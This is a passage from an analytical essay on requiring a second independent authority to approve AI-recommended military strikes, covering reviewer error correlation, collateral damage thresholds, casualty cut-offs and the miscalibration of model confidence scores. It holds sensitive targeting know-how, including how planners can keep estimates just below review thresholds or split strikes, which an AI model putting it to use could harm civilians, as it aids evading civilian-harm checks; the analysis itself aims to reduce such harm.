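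The second officer's refusal must stop the strike without the commander's agreement, and so must the officer's silence. If the strike goes ahead unless the officer objects within sixty seconds, the officer has only a chance to object. A unit that sets a maximum delay, as the article in The Cove proposes, must decide what happens when the time runs out. It may also want to allow appeals against a refusal. A higher commander could hear them without making the veto worthless, as long as that commander hadn't been pressing for the strike and had to record the reasons for overriding the refusal.

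### Four hard cases

A deputy who sees only the AI system's summary is a second authority but hardly an independent check. ARI, a US policy group, gives the example of an officer who authorises a strike after reading a confidence score, without time to ask whether the signal the model matched to a vessel really comes from the vessel in the image. A deputy who saw only the same score would have the power to refuse but no basis for doing so.

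A superior who set the pace of strikes has all the power the rule could give, and perhaps a wider view of the campaign. But if the superior has demanded two hundred targets by morning, each refusal makes that goal harder to reach. Human Rights Watch (2026) argues that a party that deliberately shortens the time for verifying targets can't use the lack of time to excuse failing to take legally required precautions. The legal risk might make the superior more careful, but a senior officer from outside the operation would be a better choice.

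A partner nation's officer usually has less incentive to please the commander, because the commander doesn't control that officer's career. Coalitions often give each country a "red card" holder, who can keep that country's aircraft or bases out of a strike. The red card holder is a second authority only if the strike depends on those aircraft or bases. Otherwise the commander can send other aircraft, and the refusal keeps the partner out of the strike but does little to protect civilians. The partner may also use the same software and estimation method as the commander, and so miss the same errors.

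A second AI model can't serve as the second authority, because it isn't an officer and can't be held accountable for a decision, but it could help the officer who does. War on the Rocks proposes using AI as a "live red team" that continuously tests each targeting recommendation against legal, ethical and strategic criteria. A model might be good at finding contradictions in a long file, such as the bakery vans in one photograph of a supposed drone store, and fatigue would not affect it at the end of a shift.

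A second authority's independence depends mostly on its data. Two models from different companies that use the same incomplete map will both miss a clinic that isn't on it. Models trained on similar data may also make similar mistakes, and their agreement could make an officer more confident than the evidence justifies. The most useful second model would probably use different sources and report only its disagreements with the first, which the officer would then investigate.

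AI might also free up time for human checking. During a US Army exercise, a pilot AI assistant cut the time civil affairs staff needed to validate civilian information by 97 per cent, according to the Department of War. The department gives no figure for accuracy, so it is unclear whether the staff caught as many errors.

### How often two checkers miss the same error

The value of a second officer depends on how often both people miss the same error. Let m₁ be the share of wrong recommendations that the commander misses, and m₂ the share that the second officer misses when judging all of them alone. The correlation r measures how far their misses coincide. At r = 0, knowing that one of them missed an error tells you nothing about whether the other did. At r = 1, they miss exactly the same errors, which is possible only if their miss rates are equal. The share that both miss is:

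joint miss = m₁·m₂ + r·√(m₁(1 − m₁)·m₂(1 − m₂))

The product m₁·m₂ is the overlap that chance alone would produce. The rest is the extra overlap that comes from shared blind spots.

Suppose each officer misses 30 per cent of wrong recommendations. The product is 0.30 × 0.30, or 0.09, and the square root comes to 0.21, so the joint miss is 0.09 + 0.21r. That gives:

- 0.09 if r is 0;
- 0.195 if r is 0.5;
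- 0.30 if r is 1, which is no better than the commander alone.

Suppose a commander and a second officer each catch 70 per cent of wrong recommendations, but tend to miss the same ones. Out of 100 wrong recommendations, the commander misses 30, and the second officer misses 19.5 of those 30, or 65 per cent. The second officer therefore catches only 35 per cent of the errors that the commander let through, which are the only errors a second officer is needed to catch.

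The officers' misses can be highly correlated even if they never speak to each other. Suppose 20 of the 100 errors can't be detected from the shared file, like the missing clinic, so both officers miss all of them. Each officer also misses 10 of the remaining 80, and these misses are independent, so each still misses 30. On average, both miss 80 × (1/8)², or 1.25, of the detectable errors, which brings the joint misses to about 21 and the correlation to about 0.58. More diligence could at best reduce the joint misses to 20. If the second officer gets a newer photograph that reveals half of the hidden errors, and spots them, the joint misses fall to about 11.

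Each officer may also work less carefully because the other exists, which psychologists call social loafing. If both now miss 40 per cent and r is 0.5, the joint miss rate is 0.16 + 0.5 × 0.24, or 0.28, barely better than the 0.30 for one careful officer. If r is 0.75, the joint rate is 0.34, which is worse than having one careful officer alone. The same habit can start before the first approval. *Proportionality under Pressure* (Dorsey, 2025) points out that people often treat errors in decision support systems as non-critical because they presume that human oversight will correct them. Engineers may then rely on the commander to catch errors while the commander relies on the second officer.

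All these rates are invented, and no correlation for real targeting officers seems to be public. The formula still helps in comparing designs, because it shows that a command can gain as much by giving the second officer different evidence as by finding a more skilled one.

### Two consents also stop more sound strikes

Either officer can refuse a strike, so requiring a second consent catches errors but also blocks more sound strikes. If each officer wrongly refuses 5 per cent of sound strikes and their mistakes are independent, at least one of them will refuse 9.75 per cent of sound strikes (1 − 0.95²).

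Suppose software makes 1,000 recommendations and 50 are wrong. Each officer approves 30 per cent of the wrong ones and refuses 5 per cent of the 950 correct ones. The table assumes the same correlation applies to both kinds of mistake.

| Arrangement | Wrong strikes that go ahead | Sound strikes blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One officer | 15 | 48 |
| Two officers, r = 0 | 4.5 | 93 |
| Two officers, r = 0.5 | 10 | 70 |
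| Two officers, r = 1 | 15 | 48 |

A more independent second officer blocks more wrong strikes but also more sound ones. In this example the officer blocks about four additional sound strikes for each additional wrong one, whether r is 0 or 0.5. That would be a good trade if the wrong strikes would have hit occupied homes and the force could return to the sound targets the next day, but a bad one if the sound targets were launchers about to fire.

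A command can improve the trade-off between stopping bad strikes and blocking sound ones by asking the second officer for a specific reason to refuse, such as a doubtful identification or an unlisted civilian site. An officer who can refuse because of vague unease will probably block more sound strikes, although experienced people are sometimes uneasy for a good reason they can't yet put into words.

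### Re-estimating without seeing the first answer

In a blind re-estimate, a second analyst starts again from the source imagery without knowing what the software or the first analyst concluded. It could work like this:

1. A coordinator sends the analyst the imagery, the coordinates, the proposed weapon and the planned time of attack, but withholds the software's labels, the confidence score and the first estimate.
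2. The analyst records what each building appears to be, which civilian sites are nearby, how many people are probably there, and what the evidence doesn't show.
3. The analyst makes a collateral damage estimate and submits it. Nobody can edit it after that.
4. The second officer compares the two estimates. If they disagree about a building's function or the CDE level, or if the casualty figures are too far apart, the strike waits until someone explains the difference.

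In the example of the flats that the software mislabelled as offices, the first estimate is 1 casualty at night. The second analyst notices washing on the balconies, treats the building as homes and predicts 6. With a cut-off of 4, this changes the result for a night attack from "low" to "high". The disagreement is more useful than either number because it reveals that the building was misread. Averaging the two estimates would give 3.5, which is below the cut-off, and would hide the mistake.

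The analyst should check the target as well as its surroundings. Sari divides the legal duty to verify a target into four elements: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding the target's legal character, and tying that decision to the particular person or object under attack. He writes about autonomous weapons, but the same duty binds an officer reviewing an AI recommendation. Verification must also come before any proportionality assessment, because the proportionality rule concerns attacks on military objectives. A second analyst who recalculates only the casualties has not checked whether the target was correctly identified.

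A blind analyst will still miss a clinic if the imagery predates it. Being asked about a building also suggests to the analyst that it may be a target. To reduce this bias, a coordinator could include several buildings that nobody plans to strike and ask the analyst to identify each one. This makes the check more independent but adds work, and in dynamic targeting there may be time for only a quick look at the target and its neighbours.

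### Measuring the catch rate with planted errors

A command can't learn a reviewer's catch rate from refusals alone, because it doesn't know how many errors the reviewer missed. It could find out by planting recommendations it knows are wrong and counting how many the reviewer stops. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, by projecting images of fake weapons onto X-ray pictures of real bags.

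The planted errors should resemble real ones. Test staff might label the flats as offices, replace a current image with an old one or, most importantly, delete the clinic from the map. The test also needs a reliable way to stop a planted recommendation from becoming an attack, such as a lock that keeps it from reaching a weapon crew. Using archived targets in an exercise would be safer, but officers who know they are in an exercise may check more carefully than usual.

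A small test gives only a rough estimate of how often an officer catches errors. If an officer catches 35 of 50 planted errors, the measured catch rate is 70 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 56 to 81 per cent. A unit that plants one error a week would need almost a year to complete a test of that size.

A command can also use planted errors to measure the correlation if both officers judge every one, including those the other has already refused. Suppose each officer misses 30 out of 100, and 20 of those are the same errors. The joint miss rate is 0.20, and r is (0.20 − 0.09) ÷ 0.21, or about 0.52. The command would then know to change what the second officer sees before spending money on more training. The same test would also measure false blocks if it included archived strikes that turned out to be sound.

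### Who could do the work

US forces have some experience of including independent analysts in targeting. US Central Command brought in red team and civilian environment analysts for Operation Poseidon Archer, its strikes on Houthi forces in Yemen, according to the Department of War. A red team examines a plan from other points of view, including the enemy's, and looks for alternative explanations. The department's account does not suggest that these analysts could stop a strike.

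Civilian harm specialists are probably the most likely to find the clinic, since they study where people live and which services they use. They may not be qualified to judge the military value of destroying the warehouse, so a veto limited to the target's identification and the risk to civilians might suit them. Red teams are better placed to question whether the building is a drone store. But if they object to everything, commanders may learn to ignore them.

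A separate CDE cell could do blind re-estimates most easily because its analysts already know the method, but it would need an imagery analyst to check the target identification. In all these arrangements, the analysts could do the checking while an officer outside the commander's chain of command held the veto.

The United States has recently been losing people with these skills. In May 2026 the Pentagon's inspector general published a review of a 2022 plan to reduce civilian harm (Department of Defense OIG, 2026). The plan had 11 objectives and 133 actions. In February 2025 the inspectors judged seven objectives mostly complete, but by the end of September the Pentagon had not fully met any of them. Fourteen parts of the department reported difficulty hiring and training qualified staff, whose skills include targeting, red teaming and analysis of the civilian environment. The department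 had also not finished creating the personnel codes and career tracks that would let it find such people quickly.

Some of the progress was later reversed. The Army reopened its red team school in 2023 as part of the plan but later stopped paying for instructors. One regional or functional command told the inspectors that it had largely given up its civilian-harm staff and functions by March 2025. Staff at the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence fell from about 40 in January 2025 to 9 by the end of September. The Department of War calls this a reduction of about two thirds, although by its own figures the cut was more than three quarters. In July 2026, an interviewee told The Intercept (2026) that most of what the remaining staff produced was "neither institutionalized nor operationalized".

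The review also found that the Joint Staff had not standardised the level of intelligence confidence that an approving officer needs for positive identification. The Joint Staff replied that the plan had never required it to. This matters for a second check because two officers can both report "high confidence" and mean different things. The Department of Defense OIG's related February 2026 advisory, *The DoD Should Standardize Terminology for Targeting*, is classified.

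The Pentagon's policy chief, Elbridge Colby, disagreed that a new plan was needed to ensure compliance with the law. He pointed out that the center still had full-time staff and expected a review of the related policies to finish by the end of 2026. Just Security has noted concerns about the inspector general's political independence, but found that many conclusions of the inspector general's review match earlier research by the Center for Civilians in Conflict, an advocacy group.

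It is hard to say how many people a second-authority rule would need. The inspectors mention a department-wide study of staffing for civilian-harm work, but that work includes investigations, training and policy as well as checks before a strike. Their review does show that a command can't count on borrowing experienced reviewers, because the Pentagon has let many of them go.

### Whether divided approval blurs command responsibility

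Armed forces usually put one commander in charge of an operation, partly so that someone clearly answers for the result. Critics of dual approval can argue that it weakens this accountability. After a bad strike, the commander could say that the second officer had checked the target, and the second officer could say that the commander had ordered the attack. Senator Schiff's bill to name one accountable commander reflects the same concern.

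The legal side of this objection has a fairly good answer. A second authority can refuse a strike but can't order one, choose another target or change the mission, so the commander is still the only person who gives the order and answers for it. The second officer answers for the narrower question of whether consenting was reasonable on the evidence available. The law doesn't assume that only one person is responsible. An officer whose consent is necessary probably counts among those who "decide upon" an attack under Article 57, and so takes on the duty to verify the target without relieving the commander of it.

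Records would make the independence requirement easier to apply. Marijan calls for operators, commanders and legal advisers to keep documentation that supports independent review. For dual approval, each officer could record what they looked at and why they agreed before reading the other's entry. An investigator could then see whether the second officer examined the imagery or just signed below the commander's name.

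The objection is stronger as a claim about behaviour, because two officers may each know what they are legally responsible for and still check less carefully when someone else is checking too. Scoring each officer separately on planted errors would help, because one officer's good score could not conceal the other's poor one.

Refusals raise a harder problem, because the commander is responsible for soldiers' safety but cannot approve a strike alone. If the second officer blocks the strike on the warehouse, drones from it might kill soldiers the next day. A right of appeal to a higher commander would reduce this problem but add delay. The command would also have to review refusals as seriously as it reviews strikes, or it would not learn whether its second officers were being careful or too cautious.

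## Thresholds based on collateral damage level, protected sites or expected casualties

Most commands would not have enough officers to review every strike twice, so a second-authority rule needs a threshold. The simplest option is to use the same triggers that already send some strikes to a higher commander.

### How strikes already move up the chain

The last of the five questions in the US estimation method is whether the next level of command must decide. The answer depends on the rules of engagement, the orders that tell a force when and how it may use weapons. According to the Joint Staff's 2009 briefing *Joint Targeting Cycle and Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology (CDM)*, these rules determined who could approve a strike based on the result of the estimate and the type of target. For example, a colonel might be able to approve a "CDE 3 Low" strike on a vehicle but not a "CDE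 5 Low" strike on a television station. The Secretary of Defense or the President sets the thresholds for each operation. If they set none, the commander responsible for the region may do so.

The most serious cases go through the Sensitive Target Approval and Review process. Under the 2015 instruction from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, a target is "sensitive" if the likely harm to civilians, the political consequences or other adverse effects exceed limits set for the operation. This includes every target rated "CDE 5 High", which means that predicted casualties exceed the non-combatant casualty cut-off value (NCV). The Secretary of Defense or the President must approve strikes on sensitive targets, unless they have delegated that power.

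A target can also be sensitive when predicted casualties are low, for example if a strike's effects would unavoidably cross a border, or if the strike could release a toxic cloud from a nearby refinery or fertiliser plant or flood homes by breaching a raised canal. These triggers depend on what is near the target rather than on the casualty estimate, so they can still work when that estimate is wrong.

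Commanders also keep a restricted target list of lawful military targets on which they have restricted attacks, such as a telephone exchange that gives them useful intelligence. Each entry explains the restriction and names the authority who must approve an attack. A command could add a second authority to these entries in advance to save time in a crisis, but this would not help with targets that software has only just found.

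In a coalition, the approval rules can depend on whose aircraft drops the bomb. The Joint Staff briefing says that in Afghanistan in 2009, US rules applied to US aircraft and other rules applied to everyone else's. Strikes on the same building with the same collateral damage estimate could therefore need different approvals. If a second-authority rule applied only to one country's aircraft, commanders could easily avoid it, perhaps unintentionally, by assigning the strike to a partner. Applying the rule to every AI-recommended strike, regardless of whose aircraft carries it out, would prevent this, provided the partners agreed.

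### Who can change a no-strike entry

Under the 2015 rules, only the commander responsible for the region, or a designated representative, may change the status of an entry on the no-strike list, unless a higher authority says otherwise. Staff record the time and reason for the change, add a second code to the database for the building's military use, and keep the original civilian code.

A force may attack without this procedure if the strike is urgent and intelligence confirms that the enemy is using the site for a military purpose, or if troops are taking fire from the site. Both exceptions are reasonable, since soldiers under fire from a school can't wait for a distant headquarters to update a database. But they remove a senior check in dynamic targeting, when the approving officer has the least time to notice a mistake.

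The Joint Chiefs of Staff advise commands to have a former no-strike site's civilian record removed, leaving only the military one, if the site shows no sign of returning to civilian use after 12 months. Analysts should keep the removed entry under review. If they don't, and soldiers occupying a school leave in the fourteenth month, the next officer to open the file may see it listed only as a barracks, with nothing to show that it was ever a school.

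### Category I and Category II objects

The US method sorts protected places into two categories by sensitivity. In the 2015 version they are:

| Category I | Category II |
|---|---|
| Embassies and other diplomatic property | Homes, hotels and other civilian accommodation |
| Religious, cultural and historical sites, including cemeteries | Meeting places, such as markets, parks, theatres and stadiums |
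| Property of international and non-governmental organisations | Utilities and public services, such as power stations, fire stations and banks |
| Medical facilities, schools and day-care centres | Places that process, store or distribute food |
| Refugee camps, prisons and prisoner-of-war camps | |
| Dams, dikes and plants that could release toxic material | |
| Facilities that support human space flight | |

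Category I forms the core of the no-strike list. The categories don't measure how many people a strike might kill, and the law forbids deliberate attacks on civilian flats and schools alike. A threshold based only on Category I sites would not cover a block of flats beside a target, even though the flats may well hold more people at night than anywhere else in the street.

In 2009 the Joint Chiefs of Staff also put any building of unknown function in Category II. The 2015 tables no longer list such buildings, although analysts must still count every structure that isn't clearly uninhabitable. The older wording would be useful in a rule for AI recommendations because it makes uncertainty about a building's function a reason for care. It would work only if the software could label a building "unknown", since a program that must choose between "home", "shop" and "storage" will assign one of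 those labels even to buildings it can't identify.

### The casualty cut-off and its removal

The cut-off value grew out of a strike that was called off on 7 October 2001, the first day of the US war in Afghanistan. Defense Daily recounts that an armed drone found the Taliban leader, Mullah Omar, in Kandahar, but a lawyer at US Central Command stopped the attack because the four people around him might have been civilians. Peter Gersten, who headed the drone operations cell, believed they were bodyguards. Omar drove away and the Americans lost track of him.

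Gersten says that Central Command held a conference some months later to agree on casualty limits in advance, mainly to defend commanders' decisions against lawyers and others who questioned them. If the limit was six and the commander counted four bystanders, the strike could go ahead. On this account, the limits were meant from the start to permit strikes as well as restrain them.

The casualty limits varied widely. The limit was 30 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. During much of the Obama administration it was zero for most targets, until the rules loosened at the end of 2016. Gersten, who became a deputy commander in the campaign against Islamic State, says the limit also depended on the target's importance. It was 30 for Osama bin Laden and typically zero for a low-level commander. He gives no standing limit for Afghanistan, and the six in his account is only an illustration.

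A limit of zero didn't rule out strikes that were likely to kill civilians, because an officer could ask for a higher number. Gersten recalls waking General Lloyd Austin, then head of Central Command, to ask for an NCV of 15. He says Austin agreed "100 times out of 100" and told him to do what he thought best. This is one officer's memory, and he may have asked only when he had a strong case. Still, if a senior commander never refuses, having to call him may create a record but probably does little to restrain strikes.

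The Pentagon dropped the cut-off value from its doctrine in 2018. A spokesman told Defense Daily that the department had not found it "effective or useful". The current instruction is unpublished, so outsiders can't tell whether the Pentagon has restored a number, or how analysts separate "low" from "high" at Level 5 without one.

Marc Garlasco, who worked on US targeting in 2003 and later advised the Dutch organisation PAX, argued that the number was only as good as the casualty estimate behind it. His team had relied on old census figures for Iraq. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, objected to the zero limit in particular. He said it went well beyond what the law requires and prolonged the war, giving Islamic State more time to commit atrocities.

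Supporters of the cut-off value gave more practical reasons. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch said it forced commanders to discuss what level of civilian harm was acceptable before entering a conflict. Chris Woods, then director of the monitoring group Airwars, thought commanders who fight mainly from the air need such a check because they are too detached from the people below. He also said that lower limits lead to less civilian harm. That is plausible, but the article gives no figures, and a fair comparison would have to account for the intensity of fighting in each campaign.

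Garlasco's objection is a good reason not to treat the estimate as a forecast, but a weaker reason not to use it to choose which strikes need review. If strikes with an estimate of six usually do more harm than strikes with an estimate of zero, a cut-off will send roughly the right ones for review, even if the actual figure is twelve when the estimate is six. Without a public comparison of estimates and outcomes, though, it is unclear whether higher estimates do usually mean more harm. If the number were dropped, someone would still need a threshold for deciding which strikes go to a higher commander, and it would be harder to check afterwards whether they had followed it.

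### Casualty limits reported in Gaza

In April 2024 Yuval Abraham's Israeli intelligence sources described much higher limits. They said that early in the war that began in October 2023, the army allowed strikes on junior militants that would kill up to 15 or 20 civilians, and approved strikes on some senior Hamas commanders that would kill more than 100. The New York Times reported in December 2024 that an order issued on 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers risk killing up to 20 civilians in each strike. It also reported that in earlier conflicts in Gaza, officers had approved many strikes only after concluding that no civilians would be hurt.

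The Israeli military disputes Abraham's account. It says it assesses the military advantage and expected harm for each target individually, and doesn't attack when the harm would be excessive. It acknowledged to the Times that its rules of engagement changed after 7 October, but said its forces had followed the law.

If the reports are accurate, they show a weakness in any second-authority rule that uses the casualty limit as its trigger. With a limit of 20, a strike expected to kill 19 civilians needs only one approver. A commander could also raise the limit in a single order, which would remove the second officer from hundreds of strikes without mentioning the second-authority rule. A command can avoid this by giving the second-authority rule its own, lower threshold and requiring someone outside the operation to agree to any increase.

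### A three-tier rule and four targets

The invented rule below combines the estimate with triggers that don't depend on it. The casualty limit is four.

| Who must approve | When |
|---|---|
| One approver | The estimate ends in "low" at Levels 1 to 3, and no independent trigger applies |
| The approver and a second authority | The estimate ends in "low" at Level 4 or 5, or an independent trigger applies |
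| A senior commander and a second authority | The estimate is "CDE 5 High", or the target has ever been on the no-strike list as a Category I site |

The independent triggers are:

- the newest clear image of the target and its surroundings is more than 30 days old;
- a Category I site or a building of unknown function lies within 300 metres;
- the target or a building within 300 metres has changed status in the past two years;
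- nobody has confirmed the target's function in the past six months using a source other than the software.

In the top tier, the senior commander replaces the usual approver, but the second authority must still consent. Otherwise the most dangerous strikes would need only one person's approval.

The first target is a radar truck on open ground, two kilometres from the nearest building. An analyst has identified it on live video, and the estimate is "CDE 1 Low". No trigger applies, so one officer can approve the strike.

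The second is the drone warehouse near the unlisted clinic. Its collateral damage estimate is "CDE 3 Low", which by itself would let one officer approve the strike. But the newest image is 60 days old, so the rule requires a second authority, who can ask for a new image before deciding.

The third target is a telephone exchange that the enemy's army shares with civilian customers. Because it is dual-use, it goes straight to a casualty estimate, which is nine casualties by day and three at night. A daytime strike needs the senior commander's approval. A night strike is under the limit but still needs approval from a second authority.

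The fourth is a school that the database records as a barracks. The army moved out five years ago and a primary school moved in, but nobody updated the record. There are no other civilian buildings nearby, and the method doesn't count people inside a purely military target, so the estimate is "CDE 2 Low" and includes none of the children. The image is ten days old. The school isn't on the no-strike list, and the database shows no change of status, so the first three triggers don't apply. The strike goes to a second authority only because of the fourth trigger, since nobody has recently confirmed what the building is.

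| Target | Approval based on the estimate alone | Approval under the full rule |
|---|---|---|
| Radar truck | One approver | One approver |
| Warehouse with an unlisted clinic nearby | One approver | Second authority |
| Telephone exchange, by day | Senior commander and second authority | Senior commander and second authority |
| Telephone exchange, at night | Second authority | Second authority |
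| School recorded as a barracks | One approver | Second authority |

Under a threshold based only on the estimate, the school gets no more scrutiny than the radar truck. Outdated intelligence may have played a similar part in the Minab strike. Even under the full rule, the second officer needs evidence from outside the file to find the mistake. An image taken on a school morning might show children in the yard, and a public map might name the school.

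The extra triggers also create more work. If each of the four applied to 15 per cent of targets, independently of the others, they would send about 48 per cent of targets to a second authority (1 − 0.85⁴). In a dense city, almost every target has a school, clinic or mosque within 300 metres. The command could shorten the distance to, for example, 100 metres, but the distance should be the same for every weapon, because if it shrank with the size of the bomb, the trigger would again depend on the planners' choices.

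### Errors that lower the estimate

Using the estimate as a threshold has practical advantages. The result is already on the approver's screen, so applying the rule takes seconds. An investigator can later compare the recorded level with the approvals. Analysts already learn the levels in training, so the command would not have to teach a new scale.

The main weakness of these thresholds is that they depend on the same estimate the second authority is meant to check, so a strike can escape review if its estimate is wrongly low. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 targets should go to a second authority because of the danger to civilians, but missing sites and wrong labels push the estimates for 20 of them below the threshold. The second authority would miss those 20 however well its officers were trained, because it would receive only the other 80 files.

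Triggers based on old imagery, nearby protected sites and unconfirmed functions can catch some of those 20. They aren't completely independent, because a clinic missing from the database also can't set off the protected-site trigger. Checks based on the age of the evidence are more robust because they don't require anyone to know what has changed.

A command could also send a random 5 per cent of the strikes below the threshold to a second authority. With 920 such targets, that would add 46 reviews, which would include on average only one of the 20 hidden errors. Random selection is therefore a poor way to catch particular mistakes, but after several months it would give the command some idea of how many errors were passing below the threshold, as long as the reviewers used fresh evidence.

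### Planning just below the line

Once planners know the threshold, they can adjust a strike to stay under it. Often this is the purpose of the method, since a smaller bomb, a different aimpoint or an attack when a building is empty can reduce the danger to civilians. Adjustments are a problem when they lower the estimate without reducing the danger.

The method leaves analysts to make some judgments that affect the casualty figure. When nearby buildings vary in strength, for example, an analyst may base the hazard area on the weakest one or a stronger one, and using the weakest can produce a higher estimate. Analysts also leave out buildings they judge to be shielded from the blast by other structures. The Joint Chiefs of Staff require analysts to be consistent and to tell the commander what they assumed. An honest analyst under pressure could still favour the assumptions that avoid a delay.

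To guard against this, the system should keep every version of the estimate. If the first version was above the threshold and a later one is below it, the second authority should see both, unless the planners changed the weapon, aimpoint or time of attack. The command can also check how a unit's estimates are distributed. If the threshold is four and the unit's records show 40 strikes with an estimate of four but only three with an estimate of five, someone should find out why. The planners may have switched to smaller bombs or chosen assumptions that keep the estimate from exceeding the threshold.

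Dividing one attack into several is another way to stay below a limit. Strikes on two neighbouring buildings, each estimated to put four people at risk, would each fall below the limit, although together they put eight people at risk. The rule should therefore add up the estimates for strikes in the same area on the same day.

Some units may avoid the procedure by claiming self-defence. Margulies, in *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict* (2023), writes that certain US targeting units relied too heavily on claims of self-defence against an imminent threat. This let them sidestep the rules and the deliberate targeting process that senior officials had set up to limit civilian harm. A second-authority rule can't remove the right of self-defence, and soldiers under fire shouldn't have to wait for a second signature. But the unit can record each claim, with the video and radio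 traffic, for an outside officer to review afterwards. A unit that claims self-defence in most of its strikes should have to explain why if similar units rarely do.

### When a limit becomes an allowance

A casualty limit determines who must approve a strike, not whether the strike is proportionate. Killing three civilians to destroy one lorry might be excessive, while a strike expected to kill ten might be lawful if it would stop a major attack. But a busy officer who may approve up to four expected civilian deaths could easily come to assume that any strike within that limit is proportionate.

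Gersten describes the numbers as a way to settle arguments with lawyers, which suggests that this isn't just a misunderstanding by junior staff. An AI system could strengthen the habit if it showed a green light for every strike below the limit, because that would present a rule about who decides as a judgment on the strike.

A command can reduce this risk by having the approving officer write a sentence explaining why the target justifies the expected harm, instead of confirming that the estimate is below four. The software would show the estimate without a colour or a recommendation. The command could also report the total expected civilian deaths each week, since fifty strikes with an estimate of three add up to 150 expected deaths even though none of them reached the limit. Officers might copy the same sentence from one strike to the next, but a reviewer could spot that more easily than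 an unwritten assumption.

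## Thresholds based on the probability of civilian harm

The Cove's list of possible triggers also includes the probability of civilian harm. A probability threshold could catch errors that the collateral damage estimate misses, such as the school recorded as a barracks. But it would work only if someone could estimate how likely the identification was to be wrong, which is hard to do.

### Three numbers that are easy to confuse

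An officer who receives a recommendation to strike the warehouse may want to know the probability of misidentification, which here is the chance that the building isn't a drone store. The officer may also want to know the probability that the strike will hurt a civilian, which depends on the weapon and the neighbours as well as on the identification. The screen usually shows a confidence score, which the model calculates from its inputs, rather than either of these probabilities.

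In an invented example, a warehouse identified as a drone store has a 5 per cent chance of being a bakery. A strike on a bakery would have a 90 per cent chance of harming a civilian. If the building is a drone store, the chance is still 20 per cent because there are flats next door. The overall probability of civilian harm is 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.2, or 23.5 per cent, of which 19 percentage points come from the case where the target was correctly identified.

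Suppose an isolated farm building has a 20 per cent chance of being misidentified. A strike would harm civilians in half of the cases where the identification is wrong and almost never otherwise, so the probability of civilian harm is about 10 per cent. With a 15 per cent threshold for civilian harm, only the warehouse strike would need a second authority's approval, whereas with the same threshold for misidentification, only the farm strike would.

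A confidence score may measure something other than the probability of civilian harm. The 94 per cent that ARI's fictional naval officer sees could be the model's confidence that the object is a boat, that the boat is of a hostile type, or that a radio signal comes from it. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) draws on press interviews to describe Lavender as ranking people by the inferred likelihood that they pose a threat. Even an accurate ranking would not show who else is in the house. A confidence score is also unrelated to the 10 per cent injury limit behind the US hazard areas, which concerns one exposed person at a set distance.

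### Why 0.94 need not mean 94 per cent

A model is calibrated if its scores match how often it is right. For example, a calibrated model correctly labels about 80 per cent of the objects it scores at 0.8 (*Generalization Under Scrutiny*, 2026). The way models produce scores does not guarantee calibration.

An image-recognition model typically gives each possible label a raw number, then converts these numbers into scores that add up to one. The usual method raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each raw number and divides each result by the total. If the raw numbers are 4 for "launcher", 1 for "lorry" and 0 for "bus", the results are 54.6, 2.7 and 1, and the score for "launcher" is 54.6 ÷ 58.3, or 0.94. Doubling all three raw numbers would leave the labels in the same order but raise the score to 0.997. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) points out that such scores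 obey the basic rules of probability but are not necessarily calibrated. Because the scores must add up to one across the available labels, a crane, which matches none of the three, could still get a high score as a launcher.

Engineers can correct the scores by testing the model on cases with known answers. The correction may fail in a new theatre (another area of operations), for example because the mix of objects is different. In a test with equal numbers of launchers and lorries, 94 of every 100 vehicles that scored 0.94 might be launchers and 6 might be lorries. If the new theatre has 19 lorries for every launcher, the same score would go to 114 lorries (6 × 19) for every 94 launchers. Only 45 per cent of the vehicles with that score would then be launchers, even though the model and the images are as good as before.

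If engineers know the new mix of cases, they can adjust for it, but the model then leaves more cases undecided. In one test in *Available Guardrails* (2026), a change of mix cut the share of accepted answers that were right to about 75 per cent. An exact adjustment raised it to about 94 per cent, but the system then accepted fewer than half of the cases. The problem is worse when the right answer changes but the inputs look the same. If displaced families move into an empty barracks, for example, the building may look the same from above, and no adjustment based on the images alone can correct for that.

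The best-known military example is an Air Force test from 2021. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports that an experimental program first received data from a sensor looking for a single missile at an oblique angle, then from another sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly above. Major General Daniel Simpson said the program was right perhaps 25 per cent of the time but was "confident that it was right 90 percent of the time". He did not say how many images were tested, and the program is now old, so the figures are weak evidence about current software. But they show how far a confidence score can drift from accuracy when the sensor and viewing angle change.

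Newer experiments on overhead imagery have found similar failures. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested 16 image models on four sets of satellite and aerial pictures, then added artificial cloud at five levels of severity. Average accuracy fell from 84 per cent on clear images to 34 per cent at the middle level and 15 per cent at the highest, and almost every model became overconfident. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was under 4 percentage points on clear images. At the middle level of cloud, it was larger for models trained on satellite or aerial imagery (40 points) than for those trained on everyday photographs (24 points). Adjusting the models' confidence scores using clear images barely changed the gap on cloudy ones.

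At the highest level the cloud covered the whole picture, which an analyst would notice at once. Changes that a person can't easily see are more worrying. *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* (Fang, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) describes how vehicle detectors trained in one region can fail in another because the roads, vehicles, lighting or image resolution differ. Training on synthetic images of the new region improved the results. This method could help a force that has some pictures of the place before fighting starts.

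Recalibrating a model's confidence scores doesn't make the model more accurate. In fog, for example, recalibration can bring a detector's confidence closer to its actual accuracy while that accuracy still falls, according to the review of earlier work in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026). A well-calibrated score of 0.6 is still useful to a second-authority rule because it can trigger a review.

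### A rule for when to refer a strike

Suppose the commander has already approved a recommendation. Call it wrong if a fully informed commander would have refused it, either because the target isn't military or because the harm to civilians would be excessive. Whether a second officer should review it depends on six quantities:

- p, the chance that the recommendation is wrong;
- c, the catch rate, or the share of these wrong recommendations that the second officer stops;
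- H, the cost of a wrong strike;
- V, the value of a sound strike;
- q, the false-block rate, or the share of sound strikes that the second officer wrongly stops;
- d, the chance that the delay loses the target.

Review prevents a wrong strike with probability p × c, so its average benefit is pcH. A sound strike survives the review only if the second officer doesn't block it and the target is still there, which has a probability of (1 − q)(1 − d). The chance of losing a sound strike is therefore 1 − (1 − q)(1 − d), or q + d − qd, and the average cost of review is (1 − p)(q + d − qd)V. The benefit exceeds the cost when:

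p/(1 − p) > (q + d − qd)V / (cH)

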